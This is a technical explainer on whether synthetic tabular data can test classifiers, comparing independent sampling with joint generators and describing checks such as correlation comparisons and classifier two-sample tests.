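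The choice of covariance can also change the ranking of models. With independent pixels, SynBench scored the vision transformer ViT-B/16 at 0.33 and the larger ViT-L/16 at 0.26, although ViT-L/16 was more accurate on CIFAR-10, SVHN and a third set of photographs. When Ko and colleagues generated noise in which nearby pixels were correlated, the two tied at 0.18 on the basic score, and ViT-L/16 led on versions of the score that put more weight on the margin. They describe SynBench as a first check when the eventual task is unknown, and recommend testing on representative real data whenever they are available.

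### What a low score can mean

Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints of an image classifier, one from early in training and one from the end, on independent-pixel images. The early checkpoint may well score higher, although the later one is better at recognizing photographs. Similarly, the classifier that adjusts weight for height scores lower than the one that uses weight alone. In both cases, the lower-scoring classifier has learned relations that are missing from the test data. A developer who used the synthetic score to decide when to stop training would stop too soon.

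A low score on synthetic data is not evidence of a good model, because an untrained network also scores about 10% on ten classes. Accuracy on real held-out data distinguishes a good model from an untrained one. If that accuracy is high, a low score on records whose features were sampled independently suggests that the model relies on relations between features. Comparing that score with the score on samples from a normal distribution with the full covariance can help show whether correlations are enough for the model to classify correctly.

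These experiments don't show how often this happens with tables. In a photograph, almost all the information that identifies the object is in the arrangement of thousands of pixels, none of which is informative alone. In a table, a single column such as fasting glucose can carry much of the information about a diagnosis, which makes some tables more like MNIST than CIFAR-10. The experiments also used neural networks trained by gradient descent, and a random forest might not learn statistics in the same order.

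## What has been measured on tabular data?

In the closest tabular equivalent of the image experiments, Goncalves and colleagues trained a decision tree on real cancer-registry records and scored it on synthetic records with independently sampled variables. The tree kept about 95% of its performance on tables with seven or eight variables, but only about 70% on tables with around 40. Mozo and colleagues instead trained on independent draws and tested on real traffic. Two other studies used synthetic test sets from generators that model the features jointly.

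### Cancer-registry records

The registry data covered 169,801 cases of breast cancer, 112,698 of respiratory cancer, and 84,132 of lymphoma and leukaemia. Every variable was categorical, and some had more than 200 possible values. Goncalves and colleagues made a small and a large table for each group of cancers, and used each method to generate ten synthetic datasets from each table.

The tree predicted each variable in turn from the others. The result is the tree's score on synthetic records divided by its score on held-out real records, averaged over all the variables. Independent sampling gave ratios of 0.94 to 0.97 on the small tables and 0.68 to 0.70 on the large ones.

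The table compares it with five joint generators on breast cancer data. "Categories covered" compares the number of categories per variable in the synthetic and real data. "Correlation error" is the square root of the summed squared differences between the real and synthetic correlations. The last column gives the share of 10,000 synthetic records that failed at least one of the registry's roughly 1,400 consistency checks.

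| Generator | Categories covered, 40 variables | Correlation error, 40 variables | Score ratio, 8 variables | Score ratio, 40 variables | Records failing a check, 40 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent marginals | 0.99 | 8.94 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 6.2% |
| Bayesian network | 0.99 | 4.88 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.95% |
| Mixture model | 0.99 | 2.30 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 4.04% |
| Latent Gaussian process | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 3.81% |
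| Chained decision trees | 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.06% |
| GAN | 0.16 | not computable | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0% |

Sampling the label independently removed any relation between it and the other variables, so the high ratio on the small table does not show that the synthetic data preserved what the tree had learned. If category k makes up a share p_k of the labels and the tree predicts it for a share q_k of the records, the tree's expected accuracy is Σ p_k q_k. Suppose 95% of records have the same label, and a tree that is perfect on real data also predicts that label for 95% of the synthetic records. Its expected accuracy on the synthetic records is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. With two equally common labels, it is 50%.

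Several registry variables are this lopsided. In the breast cancer data, almost every record has the same value for how the diagnosis was confirmed. The variables in the small table also depended only weakly on each other. Independent sampling removes nearly all correlation, so its correlation error indicates the typical size of the real correlations. The error of 0.73 on eight variables corresponds to a root-mean-square correlation of about 0.10, and the error of 8.94 on 40 variables to about 0.23. These figures are rough because the calculation treats category codes as numbers.

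Goncalves and colleagues conclude from the small-table ratios that all the methods can transfer the dependencies between variables to the synthetic data. Independent sampling cannot, because it draws each variable separately. Their reverse measure, which compares the scores on real and synthetic data of a tree trained on synthetic records, also fails to detect the missing dependencies. Independent sampling got a perfect 1.0 on all six tables, because a tree trained on independent variables has no dependencies to learn and does equally badly on both kinds of data.

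The score seems to depend on which relations between variables a joint generator preserves. On 40 variables, the Bayesian network had about twice the correlation error of the mixture model, but its score ratio was closer to 1. The network gives each variable at most one parent and chooses the links that preserve as much of the dependence as possible. Those links may be nearly enough for a tree classifier that relies mainly on one or two strong predictors.

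The chained decision trees scored slightly above 1, so their synthetic records were a little easier to classify than held-out real patients. The trees may have copied some of their training records, and a test set that repeats records the classifier has already seen will overstate its accuracy. When Goncalves and colleagues simulated an attacker who looked for real patients with an exact match among these synthetic records, about 90% of the matches were patients from the generator's training data.

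Discarding records that fail a consistency check, as Goncalves and colleagues suggest data owners could do, would not have fixed the independent samples. If the scores are accuracies, discarding the 6.2% of records that failed could raise the ratio from 0.70 to at most 0.70/0.938 = 0.75, even if the tree had misclassified all of them. Most of the lost performance came from records that satisfied every rule. The GAN's records all passed, but contained only 16% of the categories in the real data.

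This experiment used the right direction for judging a classifier, but it fitted the distributions to all classes pooled together and sampled the label independently. A class-conditional fit would have kept each variable's own relation to the label. The ratio of 0.70 therefore does not predict the tree's accuracy on class-conditional samples, which could be higher than its accuracy on real records.

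### Cryptomining traffic

Mozo and colleagues used class-conditional sampling to generate training data rather than test data. They trained a random forest on traffic from two GANs, one for each class, in addition to the forests mentioned earlier, which were trained on real traffic and on independent normal draws. They tested each forest on real traffic, with about 400,000 normal samples and 4,400 cryptomining samples.

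The published F1-scores make the independent draws look better than they were. The confusion matrices, which count each kind of right and wrong answer, show that each published score is the mean of the F1-scores for the two classes. Normal traffic is so common that almost any classifier gets an F1-score close to 1 on it, so a forest that labelled all traffic as normal would still get a mean of about 0.50.

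The table separates out the score for mining. In the balanced experiments, the training data contained about 4,000 samples of each class.

| Training data | False alarms | Missed mining samples | F1 for mining | Published F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 183 | 459 | 0.92 | 0.962 |
| GANs | 74 | 927 | 0.87 | 0.936 |
| Independent normals | 3,682 | 1,894 | 0.47 | 0.732 |
| Real, balanced | 1,398 | 197 | 0.84 | 0.919 |
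| GANs, balanced | 970 | 1,108 | 0.76 | 0.878 |
| Independent normals, balanced | 22,648 | 839 | 0.23 | 0.601 |

About 60% of the forest's alarms were false when it was trained on draws from independent normals, compared with 4% when it was trained on real traffic. Balancing the classes made it catch more of the mining but raised the share of false alarms to 86%. Repeated runs gave similar results, and none of the published F1 scores for sets of independent draws was above 0.76.

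The comparison somewhat favours the GANs. Their score is the best of 20 randomly chosen pairs of generators, and all the figures use the best of five decision thresholds. When Mozo and colleagues instead chose from the ten best generators for each class, the published F1 rose to 0.951. But the gap between the GANs and independent sampling is too large for this selection to explain. At the default threshold, the GANs scored 0.933, real data 0.928 and independent normals 0.664.

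The choice of features also put independent sampling at a disadvantage. Mozo and colleagues picked features whose averages were close in the two classes, so that a classifier would need more than the means. They also picked features with differently shaped distributions. Some have many values near zero and a long upper tail, a shape that a normal distribution cannot reproduce. On a table with well-separated, roughly normal classes, a forest trained on independent draws might perform much better.

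It is also unclear how much of the damage came from losing the relations between features and how much from the wrong distribution shapes. Mozo and colleagues did not try sampling from the empirical marginals, which would have corrected the shapes and left the relations broken, or fitting a normal with the full covariance, which would have done the reverse. They modified their GANs to produce almost no negative values, because the features are counts and averages that cannot be negative. The best published F1 fell to 0.649, below that of the independent normals, so records whose individual values are valid can be worse for training than records with some impossible values.

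### Why one direction does not settle the other

Mozo and colleagues had a forest trained on real traffic and a generator of independent samples, but they did not test the forest on the generated samples. The F1-score of 0.732 does not show how the forest would have performed on them, because it comes from a different classifier, which was trained on synthetic records and tested on real ones.

The two results can diverge widely for the linear classifiers discussed earlier. With unlimited training data from independent normal distributions, a linear classifier learns the naive Bayes weights, which are zero for height in the height and weight example and equal for the ten redundant features.

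For a third case, suppose a blood test differs by two standard deviations on average between patients with and without a disease, and each of ten questionnaire scores differs by one. Within each class, every questionnaire score has a correlation of 0.5 with the blood test and 0.9 with the other scores. The difference in the blood test fully accounts for the difference in each questionnaire score (0.5 × 2 = 1), so the questionnaires add no information. A classifier trained on real records uses only the blood test. One trained on independent samples gives the blood test a weight of 2 and each questionnaire a weight of 1. On real records, its weighted sum has a mean difference of 14 and a variance of 115, so its accuracy is Φ(14 / (2√115)) = 74.3%.

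| Example | Trained and tested on real | Trained on synthetic, tested on real | Trained on real, tested on synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight and height | 87.4% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Ten redundant features | 70.0% | 70.0% | 94.3% |
| Blood test and questionnaires | 84.1% | 74.3% | 84.1% |

In the example with ten redundant features, the synthetic records are perfect for training but badly misleading for testing. In the example with the blood test and questionnaires, they are poor for training but give the right accuracy for the classifier trained on real data. In the height and weight example, they work for neither training nor testing.

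The registry data contain a similar reversal. On the small breast cancer table, a tree trained on real records scored as well on the GAN's records as on real ones, with a ratio of 1.00. For a tree trained on the GAN's records, the ratio between its scores on the two kinds of data was 0.75. Goncalves and colleagues suspect that the GAN covered only part of the real distribution. Hyland and colleagues pointed out that testing on synthetic records cannot detect such a lack of variety.

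Good training data need not be the closest match to the real data either. Mozo and colleagues also chose GANs by how closely the joint distribution of the synthetic features matched that of the real ones. A forest trained on the resulting traffic had a published F1 of 0.869, compared with 0.951 when the GANs were chosen for their training results. A generator's reputation for producing good training data is therefore not enough to show that it will produce a realistic test set.

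### Test sets from joint generators

Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*, set out to build a synthetic test set for health software. They used British primary-care records of 122,328 patients to predict strokes and heart attacks from 22 other variables, such as age, smoking and blood pressure. Their generator was a Bayesian network, which models each variable's dependence on certain others. They added hidden variables to represent influences missing from the records.

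They compared receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves on real and synthetic samples of 100,000 patients. A ROC curve plots the share of cases a classifier detects against its false-alarm rate as the decision threshold changes. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the classifier ranks a random case above a random non-case, so guessing gives 0.5. The real and synthetic ROC curves had similar shapes. So did the precision-recall curves, which plot the share of alarms that are correct against the share of cases detected.

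The statistical evidence is weaker than this visual match suggests. Tucker and colleagues applied a Granger causality test, a time-series method that checks whether one series helps to predict another. The synthetic curves helped to predict the real ones, with p-values below 0.001 for nearly all classifiers and sample sizes. They concluded that the curves did not differ significantly, but the test does not measure the difference between them. All ROC curves climb from 0 to 1, so one can help to predict another even if their AUCs are far apart.

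Tucker and colleagues also leave it unclear whether the classifiers they tested on synthetic patients were trained on real or synthetic ones. If the classifiers were trained on synthetic patients, the similar curves show that the two kinds of data are similarly hard to classify, but not how a classifier trained on real patients would score on synthetic ones.

The synthetic patients matched the real ones less well when more variables were compared at once. In samples of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic patients, a statistical test found no significant difference for 75% of pairs of variables, 67% of triples and 59% of sets of four. Separately, the cholesterol ratio was missing for 88% of patients, and discarding incomplete records before fitting gave a very different age distribution. A tester who fits only complete records may therefore reproduce the wrong population, even if the generator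 models the dependence between variables well.

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of differentially private synthetic data for utility and fairness*, measured the error of synthetic test sets more directly by scoring the same models on synthetic and real records. They trained logistic regressions on synthetic data generated from the Adult census table and two versions of COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants. Both the training records and the synthetic test records came from generators with differential privacy, which add noise to limit how much the output can reveal about any one person. Each result is an average over ten random splits of the real data.

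Four of the eight generators were GANs. The other four were "marginal-based" methods, which measure the joint distributions of small groups of columns and combine them. They therefore keep many relations between features, unlike sampling each column independently. For this group, Pereira and colleagues report an AUC of 0.666 on synthetic data and 0.684 on real data, and they conclude that synthetic data from these methods works well for evaluating models.

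Their results for single generators are more mixed. The table gives accuracy for the men in the Adult data, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income. They trained and tested each model on records from the generator named in its row, then tested it on real records.

| Generator | Type | Tested on real records | Tested on synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | marginal-based | 79.4% | 80.7% |
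| MWEM PGM | marginal-based | 77.9% | 77.0% |
| MST | marginal-based | 75.6% | 76.5% |
| PrivBayes | marginal-based | 70.9% | 64.8% |
| PATE-CTGAN | GAN | 69.5% | 94.2% |
| PATE-GAN | GAN | 69.5% | 85.4% |
| DP-CTGAN | GAN | 69.3% | 99.9% |
| DP-GAN | GAN | 58.5% | 85.5% |

For the best three generators, the score on the synthetic test was within about a percentage point of the score on the real one. The PrivBayes score was six points too low, and the scores for all the GANs were far too high. The four models that scored highest on their own synthetic tests were the four worst on real people.

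The 99.9% for DP-CTGAN arose because only 0.2% of the synthetic men had high incomes, compared with about 30% of the real men. A model could therefore be right almost every time by predicting a low income for everyone. The test could not expose the generator's error because the training and test records both came from that generator. A model trained on real data would not share the generator's errors in the same way. Pereira and colleagues did not score such a model on the synthetic records, so even the close agreement for AIM may not hold for one.

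Synthetic tests also differed in how well they measured bias. In the original COMPAS data, the model trained on MST's records predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 18 percentage points when tested on real records but only 10 on synthetic ones. With AIM, it was about 20 points on both. The MST model's overall accuracy for each group differed by no more than two points between real and synthetic records, so a test set can give nearly the right accuracy and still understate a disparity by almost half.

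## How can one tell whether a synthetic test set resembles the real data?

Comparing synthetic and real data one column at a time doesn't test the relationships between columns, so independently sampled data can pass perfectly. Suppose a tester shuffles every column of a real table separately within each class. Each column keeps the same values, so its mean, quantiles and histogram stay the same. But if the features are strongly correlated, nearly all the shuffled records may be off the data manifold.

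Checks on single columns can also fail to separate good generators from bad ones. On the 40-variable breast cancer table, independent sampling covered as many categories as the Bayesian network, but the decision tree did much worse on the independently sampled records. Column checks can still find negative hospital stays or values in the gap between two groups, but only a check that uses several columns at once can detect lost relations between columns.

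### Correlations and rules

The quickest check is to subtract the correlation matrix of the synthetic data from that of the real data. Some difference will arise by chance, so the tester should also compare two random samples of real records. With 40 weakly correlated features, the square root of the summed squared differences between two samples is about 1.8 by chance alone when each has 1,000 records, and about 0.18 when each has 100,000.

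Correlations should be compared within each class, because differences between the class means also produce correlation. For example, sampling the six patients' heights and weights independently within each class would leave an overall correlation of about 0.51, but none within the classes.

Correlation matrices miss relations that are not linear, that involve three or more features, or that hold only in part of the data. *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?* (Kapar, Koenen and Jullum, 2025) gives an example from the Adult census table, where age and education level have a correlation of only 0.03 overall but 0.54 among people aged 20 or younger, many of whom are still at school. A generator that ignored this relation would change the overall correlation by only 0.03.

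A tester who knows the subject can also write down rules and count how many synthetic records break each one. The tester needs to do the same count on the real records, since they contain errors and exceptions too. This check finds records of pregnant men and totals that do not add up, but it can find only violations of rules that someone thought to write down. Most of the independently sampled cancer records, for instance, passed all the registry's checks.

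### Distances to real records

Another check measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one.

1. Put the features on a common scale, and choose a penalty for a mismatch between categories.
2. Set aside some real records, and use the rest as a reference set.
3. Find the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest neighbour in the reference set.
4. Do the same for the real records set aside, and compare the two sets of distances.

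If the synthetic distances are mostly larger than the real ones, many synthetic records probably lie off the data manifold, while mostly smaller distances suggest that the generator may have copied real patients. Step 4 is necessary because a distance of 1.3, for example, can't be interpreted without knowing how far apart real patients are. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this check can also detect records in the gap between two groups.

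This check is weak when only a few columns are wrong. A record with three nights in intensive care, four on a ward and a total of nine is impossible, but it differs by only one night in each of two columns from a valid record with five nights on the ward and a total of eight. Distances also become less informative with more features. With 100 independent standardized features, the squared distance between two random real records averages 200, with a standard deviation of 28. Moving one feature by three standard deviations adds only 9 to that average.

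The nearest-record check also does not detect whether the synthetic data leave out some kinds of patient. Separate measures of realism (often called precision or fidelity) and coverage (recall or diversity) address this. One method draws a ball around each real record, just large enough to reach, say, its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Realism is the share of synthetic records that fall inside at least one ball. Coverage is the share of real records that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around the synthetic records.

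Independent sampling tends to give low realism and high coverage, because it spreads records over a region that includes most of the real data. The table compares the regions that hold 99% of the real records and 99% of the synthetic records, for normal features with correlations of 0.9.

| | Two features | Ten features |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records inside the real region | about 65% | about 1% |
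| Real records inside the synthetic region | about 97% | about 88% |

A generator that repeats a few typical patients has the opposite fault, and averaging the two measures could hide which fault a generator has. An exact copy of the real data would score perfectly on both measures, so evaluators often add a third to detect copying, as Kapar and colleagues note. The balls around isolated real records can also be very large, so unrealistic records inside them count as realistic.

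### The classifier two-sample test

A tester can train a second classifier, here called the detector, to tell real records from synthetic ones, without choosing in advance which differences to look for.

1. Take equal numbers of real and synthetic records, preferably using real records that played no part in fitting the generator. Keep the class label as an ordinary column, and add a new label, "real" or "synthetic".
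2. Split these records into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a strong classifier to predict the new label.
4. Measure its accuracy or AUC on the test set. A score near 50% means that the detector found little difference, and a score near 100% means that it can recognize almost every record.
5. As a control, randomly split real records into two groups, call one of them "synthetic", and repeat the whole procedure several times.

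The control shows how far the score differs from 50% when there is no difference to find. It can also reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as tuning the detector on its own test records, which would tend to push even the control score above 50%.

The choice of detector matters because logistic regression on the original columns cannot detect lost dependence. With enough data, it gives every record a 50% probability of being real. Its average loss is a convex function of its weights, and when all the weights are zero, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the difference between the real and synthetic means of that column. Independent sampling preserves the means, so every slope is zero and the best weights are zero.

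A detector that can use combinations of features does much better. For two normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the best possible detector is right about 76% of the time, and for ten such features about 99%. Kapar and colleagues compared three detectors on synthetic versions of eleven datasets, produced by six generators. XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, consistently beat logistic regression and random forests after they tuned its settings.

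Kim, Ramdas and colleagues (2021) showed in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two-Sample Testing* that if the detector's true accuracy stays above 50% by some fixed amount as the sample grows, the probability that the test finds the difference between real and synthetic data approaches 1. This holds for any classifier and any number of features.

Kim and colleagues describe two ways to decide whether a detector's accuracy is higher than chance would explain. The tester can keep the trained detector, shuffle the "real" and "synthetic" labels of the test records many times, and recompute the accuracy each time. Or the tester can shuffle the labels of all the records and train a new detector each time, which takes longer but may detect smaller differences. In both cases, the original accuracy must exceed about 95% of the shuffled ones for a test at the 5% level. Their consistency proof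 requires only 20 shuffles at that level, however large the sample.

A classifier's accuracy at telling real records from synthetic ones is more informative than the p-value about how serious the difference is, because a large enough test will reject almost any synthetic dataset. With 1,000 test records of each kind, an accuracy of about 51.8% is significant at the 5% level, and with 100,000 of each, 50.2% is enough.

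The classifier test is flexible, but it can be less powerful than a specialized test. Kim and colleagues compared it with Hotelling's test, a standard test for a difference in means, on normal data where the two groups differed only slightly in their means. The relative efficiency was 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the classifier test would need about 1.8 times as many records to be equally powerful. They recommend a specialized test when the likely difference is known and a classifier when it is not. If each feature was sampled independently, the synthetic data has the correct means but loses the correlations, so a comparison of correlations would be a more suitable specialized test than Hotelling's.

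### Forests trained against independent columns

Statisticians trained classifiers to distinguish real data from independently sampled data long before the current interest in synthetic tables. *Classification and Regression by randomForest* (Liaw and Wiener, 2002), which introduces a software package based on programs by Breiman and Adele Cutler, describes the method. The user labels the real data "class 1", creates "class 2" by resampling each column independently, and trains a random forest to separate the two.

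The purpose was to find groups in unlabelled data. Two real records count as similar if they often end up in the same leaf of a tree, and the user can group records by this similarity. In a dataset of crabs, the method separated the two colour forms fairly well. The method samples columns independently so that the synthetic data will lack relations present in the real data, and it depends on the forest finding those relations.

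### A simulated Parkinson's cohort

*Bayesian network modeling of risk and prodromal markers of Parkinson's disease* (Sood, Suenkel and colleagues, 2023) used a detector to check a simulated medical study. The researchers fitted a Bayesian network to data from 1,178 people who did not have Parkinson's disease at the start and had up to four visits over as long as ten years. The network modelled age and 18 markers of risk or early disease, such as loss of smell, constipation and depression. They generated an equal number of synthetic participants and trained a random forest to tell them from the real ones, using repeated cross-validation.

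The forest scored 52%, and Sood and colleagues concluded that it could not reliably distinguish real from synthetic participants. But the score was a partial AUC, which covers only the thresholds at which the forest correctly classifies at least 99% of real participants. They describe 52% as slightly better than chance, which implies the usual rescaling, in which guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%.

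On that scale, the published 52% is compatible with a detector that often tells real people from synthetic ones. If a detector's scores for the two groups followed normal curves with the same spread, one standard deviation apart, its ordinary AUC would be 76%, but its partial AUC would be only about 52.5%.

Another of their experiments suggests that some differences remained. They trained forests to predict sleep disorder, loss of smell or depression at a later visit, and tested them on real participants. Training on synthetic participants instead of real ones lowered the AUC by about 10%. Sood and colleagues suggest that small errors in single variables and in their correlations may be the cause.

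### Locating the fault

An explanation of a detector's decisions can show what is wrong with the synthetic data, which the detector's score does not. Kapar and colleagues trained XGBoost detectors on the Adult table and on synthetic versions from TabSyn, a diffusion model for tables. They measured what the detectors relied on most. Age, working hours, education level and a survey weight ranked near the top, along with several interactions between columns.

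Kapar and colleagues then varied one column at a time and plotted the detector's average estimate of the probability that a record was real. For education level, this estimate dropped between whole numbers because TabSyn had produced fractional levels that do not exist in the real table. The occupation "unknown" appeared about as often as in the real data, but the detector usually classified records with that value as synthetic. They infer that the value appeared in unrealistic combinations with values in other columns, which a comparison of frequencies would have missed.

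Explanations of single records can identify such a combination. The detector gave one synthetic person, a 17-year-old woman who had left school after seventh or eighth grade, a 3.6% probability of being real. Only 0.7% of real 17-year-olds in the table have that level of education, and the average age of everyone with it is 49. An explanation that treated the columns as independent attributed the low probability mostly to her age. One that accounted for their dependence attributed it almost equally to her age and education, and a third analysis identified the interaction between the two.

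Kapar and colleagues also searched for small changes that would make the detector classify her as real. Raising her education level and changing the survey weight worked, as did making her five years older and increasing her working hours. These alternatives show which values conflict, but not which one the generator got wrong.

A detector may react to unimportant differences, such as the number of decimal places. If that alone gives it nearly perfect accuracy, the tester learns nothing about the other columns. The tester should then round both tables the same way and retrain the detector. A low score is also ambiguous, because the synthetic data may be good or the detector may be poor.

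### Why likelihood is an unreliable check

Checking synthetic records by their probability density (also called likelihood) seems more direct, but it is not always possible or reliable. The tester fits a generative model to real data, computes the density of each synthetic record, and treats records with high density as realistic. Kapar and colleagues point out that many generators cannot calculate densities, and that for those that can, the result does not necessarily reflect the quality of the synthetic data.

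Even under a perfect model of the real data, synthetic records can have a high likelihood without resembling real ones. With 100 independent standard normal features, the log-density of a real record is on average 50 lower than that of a record at the mean. A test set made of copies of the average patient would therefore have a far higher likelihood than real patients. Comparing the distribution of the synthetic records' log-densities with that of held-out real records would expose this fault, because the comparison can detect values that are too high as well as too low.

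A further problem is that deep generative models tend to assign higher densities to simpler images. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by the density that different networks assigned to them. Images with smooth backgrounds and little detail generally ranked highest, and cluttered images ranked lowest. In four of the networks, the rankings had correlations of 0.58 to 0.90 with how well each image could be compressed. A model trained on CIFAR-10 can even assign higher densities to the simpler images of house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images.

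The preference did not come from an abundance of simple training images. Lu and colleagues retrained three of the models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, which were the most complex, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.80 to 1.00. iGPT and Glow largely kept their rankings even after training on a single complex image, but PixelCNN++ did not. Another network, DINOv2, showed little preference for simple images on CIFAR-10 but did show one on larger photographs.

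Glow's formula gives a clue to how this happens. Glow converts an image x into a code f(x) and computes

log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p₀ is a simple density for the codes and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches or compresses the space around the image. Glow's ranking had a correlation of 0.9975 with this term and only 0.588 with the density of the code. Adding a little noise to the SVHN images was enough to push their densities below those of CIFAR-10.

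Lu and colleagues experimented on images, and they do not claim to know why so many networks assign higher density to simple ones. It is not yet known whether deep models of tables do the same with simple records. Until someone tests this, a high density from such a model is weak evidence that a synthetic patient is realistic.

### From similarity to accuracy

The detector's accuracy can limit how wrong a synthetic test score is. Suppose the classifier under test is right on a share A of real records and a larger share B of synthetic ones. A crude detector could call a record "synthetic" whenever the classifier is right about it. With equal numbers of each kind, this detector would have an accuracy of

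½B + ½(1 − A) = ½ + ½(B − A).

The best possible detector is at least this accurate. If its accuracy is a, then A and B differ by at most 2a − 1. For example, if the best possible accuracy were 52%, no classifier's score could be off by more than four percentage points. This limit holds only if the detector has access to the class labels. A trained detector may also be less accurate than the best possible one, so a limit calculated from its accuracy is not guaranteed to hold.

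The actual error can be much smaller than the limit. In the height and weight example, the best detector is about 76% accurate, which allows an error of up to 52 points, but the two classifiers' errors were only 23 points and zero.

A close overall match can also hide a large error for a small group. If 5% of patients have a disease, a four-point error in the estimate of overall accuracy could come entirely from those patients. The estimated share of cases that the classifier detects would then be off by 80 points. This could happen if the generator left out the mild cases, which lie closest to the classifier's boundary and are the hardest to detect.

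A tester can look for problems near the boundary by comparing the classifier's scores on real and synthetic records, which does not require labels for the real ones. In the height and weight example, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.44 within each real class and 1.35 within each synthetic class, a difference that would be clear even with the classes mixed together. But the synthetic labels can be wrong even when the scores match. In the XOR example, the correct rule assigns half of the real records and half of the synthetic records to each class, although half of the synthetic labels contradict it.

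## How can synthetic records keep the relations between features?

To keep the relations between features, a generator has to model their joint distribution and draw each record as a whole. Some methods need only one more matrix than independent sampling, while others train a neural network on thousands of records. Methods that can reproduce more kinds of relation generally need more real records to fit.

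With any method, the tester should fit the generator to records outside the classifier's training set, in case the generator copies some of them.

### Normal distributions and copulas

A multivariate normal distribution keeps every mean, variance and correlation. To draw from it, the tester first writes the covariance matrix as Σ = LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal. The tester then fills a vector z with independent standard normal draws and computes x = μ + Lz, where μ is the vector of means. For standardized height and weight with a correlation of 0.9, the tester draws z₁ and z₂, sets the height to z₁ and sets the weight to 0.9z₁ + 0.44z₂. With 20 features, the tester has to estimate 190 correlations in each class. Every feature still follows a bell curve, so some hospital stays are still negative.

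A Gaussian copula keeps the real shape of each column as well. Within each class, it works as follows.

1. Replace each value by its rank as a fraction of the column. The 30th smallest of 100 glucose values becomes (30 − ½)/100 = 0.295.
2. Convert the fraction to the standard normal value with that share of the curve below it, here Φ⁻¹(0.295) = −0.54.
3. Compute the correlation matrix of the converted columns.
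4. Draw new records from a normal distribution with that correlation matrix.
5. Convert each drawn value back to a fraction with Φ, and take the real value at that position in the sorted column.

With a Gaussian copula, two features that rise and fall together still do so in the synthetic records, however skewed they are. But one correlation per pair cannot describe a relation that reverses or holds only in part of the data, such as the one between age and education among teenagers. In many tables, the copula also produces too few records in which two features are both extreme. If one feature is extreme, the chance that the other is too falls towards zero as the definition of "extreme" gets stricter, for any correlation below 1. Categories with no natural order have no ranks for the copula to convert. Because the copula transforms each column separately, the parts of a hospital stay generally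 no longer add up to the total, whereas a plain normal distribution preserves that sum.

With any generator, the tester can protect such rules by generating some columns and calculating the others from them. If the generator produces the nights in intensive care and the nights on the ward, the tester can add them to get the total. If it produces the lowest haemoglobin level and a gap that is never negative, the tester can add the two to get the highest level, which then can't be below the lowest.

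### Mixtures, chains and networks

A mixture model describes each class as several clouds of records, each with its own means and covariances. To generate a record, the tester picks a cloud at random according to its share of the class and draws from it. Diabetic patients could form one cloud for type 1 and another for type 2, which would leave the gap between their typical ages at diagnosis empty. Even if the features are independent within each cloud, differences between the clouds' means create correlations across the class. A model with more clouds can fit more complicated shapes, but with 20 features each cloud adds 230 means, variances and covariances to estimate. With too many clouds, some will shrink around single patients and produce near copies of them.

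Another approach builds each record one column at a time, using the identity

p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁) p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) ….

The tester draws the first column from its marginal distribution, then fits a model to predict each later column from the ones before it. If the models are decision trees, each partly finished record goes down the next tree to a leaf, and its new value is drawn at random from the real values in that leaf. Trees can handle numbers and categories together, and can learn relations that hold only in a subgroup, such as teenagers. Small leaves preserve more detail but raise the risk of copying real records.

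If the models are regressions, the tester must add random variation to each prediction. For example, if height and weight have a true correlation of 0.9, weights predicted from height without this variation would have 81% of the real variance and a correlation of 1 with height.

A Bayesian network lets each feature depend on only a few others, called its parents. Fitting it takes less data if the graph of these dependencies is right, but the network loses any relation the graph omits. With categorical features, even a few parents can require a lot of data. Three parents with ten categories each have 1,000 combinations, so a table of 5,000 patients would average five patients per combination.

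### Neural generators

Deep generative models learn the joint distribution without a graph or a formula for each column. They include GANs, diffusion models and variational autoencoders. A variational autoencoder learns to compress each record into a few numbers and to reconstruct the record from them. It can then produce new records by applying the reconstruction step to random numbers. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation*, conclude that copulas, mixtures and Bayesian networks struggle with complex, high-dimensional distributions, and that neural generators have improved considerably on them.

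Tables are still harder for these models to generate than images. Shi and colleagues point out that a table mixes numbers with categories, that only some pairs of columns are related, and that rare categories tend to disappear. Many tables are also small. Among the designs they survey, CasTGAN links several networks in a row, each generating a single feature, while GOGGLE learns a graph of the dependencies between features as it trains. The output can still contain negative ages or married children, so Shi and colleagues treat correction after generation as necessary.

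The GAN did poorly on the large cancer-registry tables, so the newest method is not always the best. For a few hundred numerical records, a copula or a chain of small trees is a sensible starting point. If a detector still finds differences, the tester can move to a more flexible model.

### Correcting the correlations afterwards

A tester can correct the correlations in an existing synthetic dataset without a new generator. *Optimal Post-processing of Synthetic Data for Pearson Correlation Matching* (Ounissi, Jävergård and colleagues, 2025) derives the smallest change that gives the synthetic data exactly the same correlation matrix as the real data while keeping the synthetic means and standard deviations. The size of the change is the sum of squared differences between the original and adjusted synthetic values.

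Their algorithm subtracts the mean from every column and rescales the real columns to the synthetic standard deviations. It then rotates the real columns, as vectors, until they are as close as possible to the synthetic ones. Rotation doesn't change the angles between columns, and correlations are the cosines of those angles, so the rotated columns keep the correlations of the real data. Finally, it adds the synthetic means back.

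For a large sample of independently drawn heights and weights whose real correlation is 0.9, the result in standardized units is

new height = 0.85 × height + 0.53 × weight,
new weight = 0.53 × height + 0.85 × weight.

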